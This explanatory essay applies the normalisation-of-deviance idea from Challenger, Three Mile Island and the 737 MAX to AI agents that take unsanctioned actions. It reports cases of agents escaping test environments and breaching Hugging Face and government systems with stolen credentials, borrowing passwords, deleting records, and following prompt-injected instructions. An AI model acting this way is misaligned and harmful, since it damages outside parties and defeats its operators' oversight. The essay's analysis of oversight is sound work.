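# Could unsanctioned actions by AI agents become normal, and what would prevent it?

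## What an unsanctioned action is, and what it would mean for it to become normal

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser, a terminal or an email account, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. For example, an agent can send an email that a chatbot could only draft. In 2025 and 2026, some agents did things that nobody had asked for or allowed. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was still evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into another company's working systems. The worry is that companies will get used to such actions. This worry is partly about software but mostly about organisations, and the idea behind it comes from a study of a space shuttle.

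### How an agent acts, and on whose authority

The model inside an agent produces only text, and a separate program carries out the actions. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how this works in Codex, the company's programming agent. The program sends the user's request to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the result to the earlier text, and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting a tool.

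A hypothetical firm uses an agent to chase unpaid invoices. The model requests the accounts ledger, and the program logs in with a password the firm gave it and passes the ledger to the model. The model then requests an email to the first late payer, and the program sends it from the firm's address. On the ledger and the mail server, these actions look like a clerk's.

The firm exercises its authority at three points in this cycle. It gives instructions, which the model receives as text. It gives permissions, meaning the accounts, passwords and files that the program can use. And it may require an approval prompt, meaning that a person must allow a particular action before the program carries it out. Permissions and prompts can block an action, while an instruction works only to the extent that the model's output follows it. K. Ramarao Kanneganti, a technology executive who spoke to The New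 Indian Express, distinguished between giving an agent information and giving it authority. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a bank transaction but not to authorise a transfer.

An unsanctioned action is one that the operator did not authorise or had forbidden, whatever its cause. The definition depends on permission, regardless of harm. If a firm orders its agent to delete a ledger and the agent does so, the action is sanctioned even if the result is a catastrophe. If the agent tidies a folder it was told to leave alone, the action is unsanctioned even if everyone likes the result. A working password does not amount to permission either, since most agents, like most employees, are able to do much more than they are allowed to do.

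By this definition, an agent can take an unsanctioned action without having a will of its own. Newspapers often call an agent that oversteps in this way "rogue", a word that suggests it has one.

### Four causes

The invented firm could meet an unsanctioned action by several routes.

*A misread instruction.* The manager writes "clear the March invoices", meaning that the agent should mark them as paid. The agent deletes them.

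An agent may take an unsanctioned shortcut to its goal. Suppose its login to the ledger has expired, and it uses the manager's password, which it found in an old message. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls this overeager behaviour in an engineering post on why an agent might do something dangerous, and lists it separately from honest mistakes. The agent understands the goal and acts to serve it, but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic adds that such behaviour is hard to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to find; each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

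An agent may take an unsanctioned action because hostile text in what it reads tells it to. For example, a customer's email might tell the agent to write off the customer's debt, and the agent does. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is possible because the firm's instructions and the customer's email both reach the model as text. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, distinguishes prompt injection from accidental damage and worries about it more because an outsider chooses the action.

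An agent with excessive access can cause damage outside its task. The firm's login covers payroll as well as invoices, so when the agent is asked to correct the spelling of a name, it corrects it everywhere, and the payroll record no longer matches the bank's. The New Indian Express describes a similar danger in which an agent told to cut computing costs might shut down systems the company needs if nobody has restricted its permissions.

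Unlike the other causes, excessive access rarely produces an action by itself, but it affects how far the effects of a mistake can spread. The agent that borrowed the manager's password could do so only because it could read the manager's mail. Real incidents are likely to mix causes in this way, which makes them harder to count by type. It also means that a remedy for one cause, such as clearer wording, may leave the others in place.

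### What happened at NASA

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase *normalisation of deviance* for the process by which an organisation comes to accept breaches of its own safety standards because no disaster has followed. She drew it from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven. In *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she told Columbia Magazine that she had looked for misconduct but found in the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedure.

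The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints between them. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned away 0.053 inches of one ring. Nobody raised this at the top-level review before the next flight. When erosion drew attention again in early 1984, engineers calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches and showed in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches cut out of it would still seal. NASA flew with that margin of about five per cent. Then in April 1985 a ring in one of the nozzle joints lost 0.171 inches, although the latest model had predicted a maximum of 0.070. NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal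 bar on flying until those involved agreed that the problem was under control, and the project manager waived it six times in a row.

Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that this did not look like recklessness to the people doing it because the warning signs came in forms that were easy to discount. Some signs were mixed, because a damaged ring was followed by a flight or two with little or no damage, so the latest repair seemed to have worked. Others were weak, because they arose in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. In time erosion became routine, and people took its regularity as proof that the machine was behaving as predicted. Each safe return strengthened that belief. The formal reviews did not correct this belief, because the senior people at them depended on the project engineers for their analysis, so each review ratified the previous decision.

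A shuttle's safe return showed only that the seals had held that day, in that day's weather, so it was poor evidence that they would hold on later flights. When the Commission compared all the flights by joint temperature, it found O-ring damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. NASA and Thiokol managers had compared only the flights with damage, which on their own show no relationship between temperature and damage.

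By the eve of the launch, the belief had also reversed the burden of proof. The forecast was far colder than for any previous launch, and Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. The temperature at lift-off was 36°F. A senior NASA engineering official said he was appalled by the advice. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Commission that a contractor normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that night his side had to prove it was unsafe, and they could not. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, pointed out to him that a proof that all the seals would fail would have turned out wrong, because five of them held even on Challenger's last flight. Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice president who first recommended against the launch and then reversed himself, testified that the roles had switched without his noticing.

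Feynman thought that NASA had been playing a kind of Russian roulette, lowering its standards a little each time it got away with it. Vaughan rejects the comparison in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. One might say that people who play Russian roulette know the odds are against them, whereas these engineers had analysed the damage and were convinced that it was safe to fly. Popular versions of the normalization of deviance tend to lose this distinction. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* (2016), describes flagrant violations that become normal although everyone involved knows better. In Vaughan's account hardly anyone knew better, which makes the process much harder to stop, because appealing to people's consciences does little when they believe they are doing nothing wrong.

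The Challenger case is famous because it ended in disaster, while organisations that drifted but were lucky or recovered leave no commission reports. The case therefore shows how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Barkett and colleagues concede the same about their own historical examples.

### Three tests of "normal"

For agents, "normal" needs a meaning that evidence could count against. The shuttle's history suggests three tests, of frequency, knowledge and standards.

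*Frequency* means frequency relative to use. Suppose that a company's agents overstep ten times in 1,000 tasks one year and 100 times in 100,000 tasks the next. The count has risen tenfold while the rate has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so a newspaper that reported only the count would make the problem seem to be getting worse. By the Commission's figures, seven of twenty-four shuttle flights had ring damage. No threshold divides frequent from rare, and the sensible level depends on how much damage an action can do. The count still matters somewhat, because people get used to what they see every day, and at 100,000 tasks a day a rate of 0.1 per cent means 100 unsanctioned actions daily.

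*Knowledge* means that the deployer or developer responsible is aware of the actions and carries on unchanged. This excludes actions that nobody has noticed. An agent that often oversteps unseen is a serious monitoring problem, but nobody has come to accept its behavior. The test also excludes a company that finds out and stops. Those responsible need not think the events dangerous, and in Vaughan's account the people at NASA did not. Her account also shows why a repair does not by itself count as change. NASA altered the putty in the joints and the pressure of its leak checks, but went on flying the same joint.

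*Standards* means that written rules or working habits change to permit what they once forbade. This change is central to Vaughan's idea. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, she says NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". The design allowed for no erosion, but NASA came to tolerate 0.053 inches because that much had already occurred, and it recorded the tolerance in waivers. With agents, a written policy might drop a required approval, or a team might stop filing reports when an agent edits the wrong file. The second kind of change is hard to document because it leaves few traces.

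Unsanctioned actions have become normal only if all three conditions are met. If breaches are frequent and known but the standard still holds, they are being tolerated, but that tolerance is under strain and may or may not last.

### Authority granted and authority that drifts

A deployer may also deliberately let an agent do more. The hypothetical firm might conclude after a trial that its agent can send reminders for debts under £500 without asking anyone. A reminder for £300 would then be sanctioned, although the identical email a week earlier was not. If we judged drift only by whether the standard now permits what it used to forbid, we would wrongly count this decision as drift. People routinely extend the authority of trainees, contractors and machines, and doing so is not deviant.

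Grants and drift differ mostly in the order of events. In a grant, someone entitled to decide permits the action before it happens. In drift, the action comes first, nothing bad happens, and someone then permits what has already been done. Paperwork is a poor guide to which has occurred, since NASA's waivers were formal decisions by an authorised manager.

A change to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows how hard it can be to distinguish sanctioned from unsanctioned actions. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default for several subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that a classifier, a program that sorts proposed actions into allowed and blocked, replaces the approval prompts. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks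 in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person. Anthropic says it tested the arrangement for several months first.

Most of this looks like a grant, meaning a public decision with stated limits and evidence gathered beforehand, but who made the decision depends on the plan. On Enterprise plans an administrator has to choose auto mode as the default. On other plans Anthropic changed the default itself, so a user who never read the announcement may have an agent with more authority than they ever considered giving it. The safety comparison is also debatable. Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through approval prompts, not whether it was as safe as a user who reads them carefully, as they are supposed to. One can call that realistic, but one can also say that people had already stopped meeting the old standard and Anthropic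 took their lapse as the baseline for the new one. On balance the change is better described as a grant, at least on Anthropic's side, because the tests and limits came before the permission. If the company later loosened those limits merely because nothing had gone wrong under them, the change would look much more like the O-ring case.

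## The case that it will become normal without outside rules

Barkett and colleagues think that AI companies are prone to loosen their limits in this way, however good the people in charge are. They compare the Challenger launch with the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019. They trace all of these disasters to the same four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, information that does not reach the people who need it, and overseers who lose their independence. They argue that all four mechanisms are present in the companies that build the most capable AI models.

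If Barkett and colleagues are right, competent people acting in good faith could complete every evaluation and sign-off and still approve something disastrous, because the drift happens inside the safety procedures. They contrast their explanation with what sociologists call the amoral calculator theory, in which managers weigh the risks of breaking a safety rule against the profit and break it knowingly. Better managers or heavier fines might be enough if that theory were right.

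The paper is about AI development in general and discusses agents mainly through one incident. Extended to unsanctioned actions, its argument would run roughly like this. Agents sometimes overstep, and usually nothing bad follows. Stopping to investigate takes time, which competitors would use to get ahead. So the company carries on, the record of harmless oversteps grows, and the next one looks less alarming than the last. Employees who would object lack either the information or the authority, and outside bodies that might object depend on the company for what they know. On this argument, nothing in the process would correct it before a disaster, so the correction has to come from outside.

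### Production pressure

When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing chose to modify the 737 rather than design a new aircraft to compete with it because, according to Barkett and colleagues, that was faster and cheaper. Regulators could also certify a modified 737 as a variant of the old one, which would spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. But the new engines were larger than the airframe was designed for, and they changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down. At first this was a minor system for rare moments when the nose pointed steeply upward. During development Boeing gave it more authority and made it rely on a single sensor, and each time someone judged the result acceptable. On both fatal flights the sensor data were faulty, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not override it.

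The claimed counterpart in AI is the race between a handful of companies, along with the rivalry between the United States and China. A safety evaluation can delay a release, and a red-team exercise, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, can give a company reason to withhold the system. People under pressure to ship may come to see both as obstacles.

Barkett and colleagues go further and claim that the burden of proof has already shifted to those who urge caution, as it did at NASA. Their evidence for this is thin. Three of the four works they cite date from 2018 or earlier, including a mathematical model of an AI race and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Such works can explain why a race would shift the burden of proof, but they cannot describe a launch meeting at an AI company today the way Roger Boisjoly described the one before Challenger's last flight.

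Deployers feel pressure too. Huang (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that Amazon set its engineers a target of using its AI coding tool for at least 80 per cent of their weekly work. Weeks later, Huang writes, the tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. This sequence does not show that the target caused the outage, but such a target makes it awkward for engineers to stop using a tool that worries them.

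### False assurance from past success

American nuclear plants had run for many years without any evidence of harm to the public. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that over those years a belief that the plants were safe enough "grew into a conviction". The Commission thought this conviction was essential to understanding why so many people had failed to take steps that would have prevented the accident.

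The industry had also studied the wrong failures. Regulators and engineers had carefully analysed the worst equipment failures, such as a break in a huge cooling pipe, and assumed that if a plant could survive those, they need not worry much about anything smaller. Automatic equipment has to respond to a large break because people don't have time to. But a smaller failure can develop slowly and leave the response to the operators, who had been given little training for serious accidents. The accident at Three Mile Island began with one of these smaller failures, a valve that stuck open.

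Barkett and colleagues find the same false assurance in AI, both in benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and in the record of past releases. When a model passes its tests and no disaster follows its release, the company concludes that both the model and the tests are good. Anyone who wants stricter tests for the next, more capable model then has to argue against a record of success. The comparison with the pipe breaks seems fair, since a benchmark also covers only the failures its designers thought of.

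Their most recent evidence is the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents, which broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The escape shows that containment failed, but not that anyone had relaxed it because earlier tests had passed without incident, which is what false assurance would require. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions, and known methods of control would have prevented the incident. Complacency would explain the inadequate precautions, but so would haste or inexperience.

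### Information that does not reach the people who need it

An incident at another plant gave warning of the Three Mile Island accident eighteen months before it happened. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators misread a rising water level and wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. No serious harm resulted, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of its power and the operators shut off the leak after about 20 minutes.

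Several people saw how much worse it could have been. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that at full power, damage to the fuel would have been quite possible, perhaps probable. In January 1978 an official at the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), pointed out that operators were likely to make such a mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which produces electricity, also analysed the problem, and his analysis went to both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that neither told the plants what their operators should do.

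On 28 March 1979 the valve at Three Mile Island opened and failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that a signal to close it had been sent, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Misled by the water level, as the operators at Davis-Besse had been, they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Coolant escaped for over two hours. If they had left the emergency cooling alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open.

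The information reached the supplier and the regulator, who could have acted on it, but it did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. Barkett and colleagues are therefore only half right to conclude that it never reached those with the authority and knowledge to act. The difference matters for agents because a developer could likewise learn from one customer's deleted database how its agent tends to overstep, and not tell its other customers. The next deployer to suffer the same loss would be in much the same position as those operators.

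Barkett and colleagues expect information to get lost inside AI companies between safety teams, product teams and leaders, who have different incentives and see different things. They cite the safety researchers who left and complained publicly that products came first. But if leaders overruled these researchers, they presumably knew what the researchers thought, so the resignations are better evidence of production pressure than of lost information.

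### Overseers who lose their independence

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, let Boeing employees act as its representatives and do much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX. Barkett and colleagues write that after decades of mostly successful collaboration, the FAA had come to trust Boeing instead of checking its work. They add that, according to a congressional inquiry, some FAA engineers objected to how certification was going and their managers overruled them.

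The nuclear regulator had a similar problem, although one purpose of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 was to separate the new NRC from the promotion of nuclear power. Five years later, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island quoted an NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still basically trying to "nurture a growing industry". The President's Commission also described how the NRC made licensing easier by labelling safety problems "generic", meaning that several plants shared them. The NRC could then license an individual plant without solving those problems.

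AI developers write their own safety policies, run most of the evaluations themselves and decide whether the results should delay a release. Barkett and colleagues compare this with Boeing's self-certification and consider it perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms. They also think it will get worse, because people learn how to examine the most capable models mainly by building them, so outsiders fall further behind each year. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* similarly complains that the companies keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms of their own scrutiny.

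The term "erosion" does not quite fit this mechanism in AI, because the FAA had some independence to lose, while oversight of AI largely began with companies assessing themselves. That may be a worse starting point, but there are signs of movement toward independent oversight. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed what had happened inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in and published their findings in August 2026. Presumably they could do so only because OpenAI gave them access.

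Investigators found misplaced conviction, unshared warnings and a compliant regulator behind the accident at Three Mile Island. This contradicts another claim by Barkett and colleagues, that such mechanisms appeared singly in the past and only now appear together. Their point about the industry's youth is stronger. None of the leading AI companies is much more than a decade old, and they have no long operating record on which to base standards, whereas Boeing had fifty years of experience with the 737.

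### Rehberger's argument about trust

In a 2025 essay, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, applied Vaughan's idea to companies that sell products built on language models and to the organisations that use them. These companies let a model's output trigger consequential actions, although a model will not follow its instructions every time, least of all when an attacker has planted text in what it reads. This usually goes well, so people become less careful, and some stop checking altogether. In Rehberger's words, they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison (2025) quotes the essay's central passage in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short post named after it.

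This argument makes far fewer assumptions than the one from Barkett and colleagues. It does not require an international race or a weak regulator, and a two-person firm that uses an agent for its invoices could drift in the same way. The breach is also easier to identify. Security researchers already know that model output is unreliable, so a deployer who acts on it unchecked is ignoring a known problem, whereas Barkett and colleagues often have to judge companies against standards that nobody has written yet.

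The possibility of attack also makes a good record less informative than it was at NASA. The weather at a shuttle launch didn't depend on the value of the cargo, but thieves may leave agents alone until they control enough money to be worth robbing. A long period without incidents may therefore mean only that nobody has seriously tried to rob them.

Willison wonders whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it does serious economic damage. In 2026, SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored trade article, held that prompt injection had still not caused a "Challenger moment" at a large enterprise. The lack of a disaster is good news, but if Rehberger is right, it encourages deployers to relax. Deployers can also relax without thinking about security at all. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* observes that when an agent seems competent, people can be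 tempted to give it more freedom before they understand how it behaves in everyday work.

In the passage, Rehberger describes a pattern he sees in the industry, but he gives no figure for how many organisations have dropped their checks or how many have kept them.

### What a clean record is worth

A small calculation shows how far past success can mislead. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real product.

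Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 runs without an unsanctioned action, and the runs were independent, so the outcome of one didn't affect the others. If its true failure rate per run is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises, so a long clean record rules out high values of p but not low ones. By convention, statisticians use the 95 per cent upper bound, which is the value of p at which the clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3 per cent.

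If the deployer now lets the agent do 30,000 runs a day, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 90 failures a day. This is an upper bound, and the true number might be zero. But a manager cannot tell from a thousand runs without a problem whether to expect 90 failures a day or none.

Large deployers can collect better evidence quickly. At 30,000 runs a day, three days without a failure would provide 90,000 clean runs and lower the upper bound to one failure a day. This works only if somebody would notice a failure. If reviewers catch half of all failures, 1,000 runs with no detected failures are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, or 180 failures a day.

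It also works only while the agent stays the same, and deployers keep changing their agents. If the developer replaces the model after the 600th run, only 400 of the clean runs come from the new model, and the bound on its failure rate is 0.75 per cent, or 225 failures a day. Some of the older evidence may carry over if the two models behave alike, but the deployer doesn't yet know whether they do.

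Wider access also restarts the count, because an agent that could only read the accounts never had a chance to pay the wrong supplier, so its record contains no trials of that failure. Attackers make the calculation even less reliable, because someone who finds a message that misleads the agent can send it a thousand times, and then the runs are no longer independent.

Real track records have been as weak as this. Huang, citing Fortune, describes an entrepreneur whose Replit coding agent performed well enough for eight days, then deleted 1,206 records of executives on the ninth. Eight clean days are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31 per cent a day (the exact figure, since 3/n is too rough for so few trials). The entrepreneur's trust had already begun to fade before the deletion, so he was less complacent than Rehberger's argument would suggest.

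The nuclear industry had more evidence and was more confident. Before Three Mile Island, American plants had accumulated about 400 reactor-years of operation. If those are treated as independent trials without a serious accident, the upper bound on the chance of one was 0.75 per cent per reactor-year. At that rate, the 72 reactors then operating would have had roughly one such accident every two years. Using probabilities from a 1974 safety study, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that an accident of this kind "should have been expected" within those 400 reactor-years.

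### How well the argument stands up

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence of drift. Safety researchers have left AI companies, the companies have revised their policies, and models that do well on benchmarks have caused concern in use. All this is consistent with drift, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. Later events are just as ambiguous. Two months after the Hugging Face break-in became public, The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a system for disclosing such cases. A company that had come to regard them as routine would have little reason to do that. But disclosure doesn't rule out drift, since NASA also documented the damage to its O-rings and kept flying.

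The authors reply that drift and learning should leave different traces in successive versions of the companies' policies. Comparing those versions could settle the question, but they have not yet done this, so the objection still stands.

The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them so thoroughly, which investigators do after disasters. The same three reports would exist whether ten organisations had been under pressure or ten thousand, so they cannot show how often pressure leads to disaster. Barkett and colleagues concede this. They also cite a review of thirty-three studies, covering oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found normalisation of deviance in every industry it examined. But the review gathered studies that had applied the concept, so it shows that drift occurs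 in many industries, not how often organisations avoid it.

This weakens the prediction of disaster more than the prediction that unsanctioned actions will become normal. The complacency at Three Mile Island seems to have extended well beyond that plant, so tolerance can be common even where catastrophe is rare. Even so, the cases can only support the claim that tolerance could become normal, not that it will.

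Engineers could measure O-ring erosion in thousandths of an inch, but people often disagree about whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or just how the model works. Barkett and colleagues concede this but argue that it makes matters worse, since nobody can correct what they cannot see. Their reply is only partly convincing, because nobody can show that a company has begun to tolerate anomalies without being able to say what counts as one.

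The difficulty is smaller for agents, however, than for models in general. One can usually tell from a log whether an agent opened a folder that its operator had placed off limits. Definitions are also improving. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains that three American agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 that define a "control incident". The term means a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an attacker. People will argue over "significant", but this objection is now much weaker.

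Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI companies know far more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. The companies employ large safety teams and publish research on what might go wrong, and some make talk of safety part of their brand. The paper answers that awareness does not help while the structures that produce drift remain in place, though it admits that this is easier to assert than to verify. Three Mile Island gives the argument some support, because engineers at the supplier and elsewhere understood the danger well and the accident still happened.

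Awareness may not reduce the danger, but it weakens Barkett and colleagues' claim that nobody is to blame. In Vaughan's account, the people at NASA believed that they were flying safely. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, however, have all called for slower development of the most powerful systems, according to The Indian Express. If executives believe that the pace is dangerous and keep to it anyway, they resemble the amoral calculators whom Barkett and colleagues wanted to leave out of their explanation. The 737 MAX raises the same doubt, since Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode them.

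Finally, the nuclear and aviation disasters happened in industries that already had outside rules. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island complained that nuclear regulations had become so voluminous that people equated compliance with safety. Barkett and colleagues think new rules alone would probably not be enough, because drift works through people who follow rules. They put more faith in overseers who do not depend on the companies for access or money. Their history is good evidence that rules can fail when regulators grow too close to an industry, but weaker evidence that independent overseers would succeed, because none of the three disasters tested such overseers.

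## The case that the fault lies with companies, not with "rogue" agents

Barkett and colleagues describe companies that drift into danger even though everyone in them means well. Other critics judge the companies more harshly. They argue that an agent does what its access and instructions allow, and that people chose both. In their view, an agent that breaks into a database is evidence of careless management, and the practice that might become normal is careless deployment.

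### The objection to the word "rogue"

In *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) argues that AI cannot think for itself or act independently. Calling an agent rogue implies it decided on its own to do something prohibited, which he thinks excuses companies like OpenAI. His main example is a set of incidents that OpenAI reported in September 2026. Agents that had failed to complete their assigned tasks got into outside databases, including some belonging to the Australian and American governments. Higgins thinks nobody had forbidden this, and that OpenAI could simply have told its agents to find the information without entering private servers.

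California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and alleged that the attack was the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

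Several engineers and security specialists reach a similar conclusion by considering what agents are given access to. Bernard Montel of the security firm Tenable, interviewed in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), says that an unpredictable agent is almost always pursuing the objective its developers set, by a shortcut they failed to anticipate. Evgeny Zaretskov, a chief security officer quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, points out that the company chose the system, connected it and decided how much authority it would have. SC Media's *Why teams must take a least-privileged access approach in the AI era* describes an impatient employee who links an AI tool to his company's shared drive and asks it to organise his files. The tool can write to the whole drive, so it also moves, archives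 and deletes everyone else's files, which read-only access would have prevented.

The dispute is partly about what "rogue" means. Chen (2026), in *Your AI Agents Can Go Rogue Without You Knowing*, applies the word to systems that depart from established behaviour, and adds that they may have no malicious intent. An agent can be rogue in that sense while its operator is entirely to blame. Headlines such as ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* suggest something stronger, but that article is mostly about a survey of unauthorised actions, and the security executive it quotes complains that organisations give agents access before they can trace or stop them.

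It is less clear that the word "rogue" protects anyone. Higgins offers no evidence that it has changed whom people blame, and it has not deterred state attorneys general. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said that OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company. TechRadar claims that companies have called their own escaped models rogue, but gives no example. OpenAI's spokesman instead used "misaligned model activity", which sounds more technical but also directs attention to the model.

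### What would become normal

Security specialists already have a standard that forbids careless deployment. The rule of least privilege, which is much older than AI agents, gives a user or program only the access its task requires. An auditor can therefore compare what an agent is allowed to access with what its job needs.

Two surveys suggest that deployers neglect the rule. According to ITPro, nearly three-quarters of respondents to a survey commissioned by the security company Aembit said that agents often receive more access than necessary. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of the 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in another survey agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Most also agreed that limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat. Yet when they named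 their two main controls, only a quarter chose defining what an agent is permitted to do, the smallest share for any option.

Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, another security company, says organisations put off restricting a new agent because it is hard to know in advance what it should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. They plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Security companies have an interest in saying their customers are underprotected, but the explanation is plausible, and it makes no assumptions about the agent's intentions.

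### Managers who calculate and managers who believe

The harshest account of company fault is the amoral calculator model, which Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, credits to Kagan and Scholz (1984). In this model, managers who knowingly break a safety rule for profit weigh that profit against the likely penalty, allowing for the chance that they will escape or delay it.

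Suppose the hypothetical firm with the invoice agent could restrict the agent's access for £50,000. Its manager estimates a 10 per cent chance of an incident that leads to a £200,000 fine. The expected fine is £20,000, so a manager who is an amoral calculator leaves the agent as it is. If the government raises the fine to £1 million, the expected fine becomes £100,000, and the same manager pays for the restriction.

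If the manager sincerely believes, after a year without trouble, that the chance is one in 10,000, the expected cost of a £1 million fine is only £100. The fine would have to exceed £500 million before the restriction seemed worth paying for. A manager who had drifted as NASA's managers did would not make this calculation, because people who think they are following a rule have no reason to consider the penalty for breaking it.

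Penalties therefore deter the calculating manager but may not directly affect the sincere one. They could still work indirectly if they gave an outsider a reason to check whether the sincere manager's confidence was justified. Montel suggests insurers, who could refuse to cover companies whose agents lack firm limits.

The Ford Pinto is the standard example of amoral calculation. As Vaughan tells it, an internal memo compared the cost of correcting a design flaw with the cost of the expected accidents, valuing each death at $200,000. Correcting the flaw cost far more, and production went ahead. But Frank Cullen, whose research on the case Vaughan calls authoritative, told her that the managers may have been following the norms of their company and industry, and may have thought the decision "simply good business". People can evidently make a cold calculation and believe there is nothing wrong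 with it.

Vaughan doubts that misconduct often comes from pure calculation. She cites Grabosky's review of seventeen cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. She also cites Simpson, who concluded from interviews that most managers do not think in terms of deterrence. These findings may not carry over to AI companies, which, unlike public bodies, compete for customers. Vaughan accepts that amoral calculation happens, and says researchers have rarely been able to observe such decisions as people made them.

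Bonta's case against OpenAI draws on both explanations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office accuses the company of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, which describes a company taking risks deliberately. His remarks about internal culture are closer to Vaughan's explanation, since a culture can lead people to run risks they no longer notice.

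Nandakumara's customers know the restriction is missing and mean to add it, but keep putting it off, so they fit neither description well. Because they already accept the standard, a deadline or a modest penalty might work better on them than on either of the other groups.

### How well this explains the incidents

The case for blaming companies is strongest when people set up a system wrongly. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had compromised the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agents aren’t flukes, they’re patterns*, the models had been told they were not connected to the open internet, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Meta then confirmed that one of its models had breached a company's systems in very similar circumstances, and both cases involved the same outside testing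 firm. A model told that it is in a closed exercise has some reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. The people running these tests gave the models both the access and the false information, so the breaches can be explained without supposing that the models rebelled.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits this argument less well. KQED reports that the models had been told to hack, but not to leave the test environment or enter another company's servers. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said that the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The models therefore used some access that nobody had given them. OpenAI calls the attack evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now "work around technical controls" and take dangerous actions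 that no human directed.

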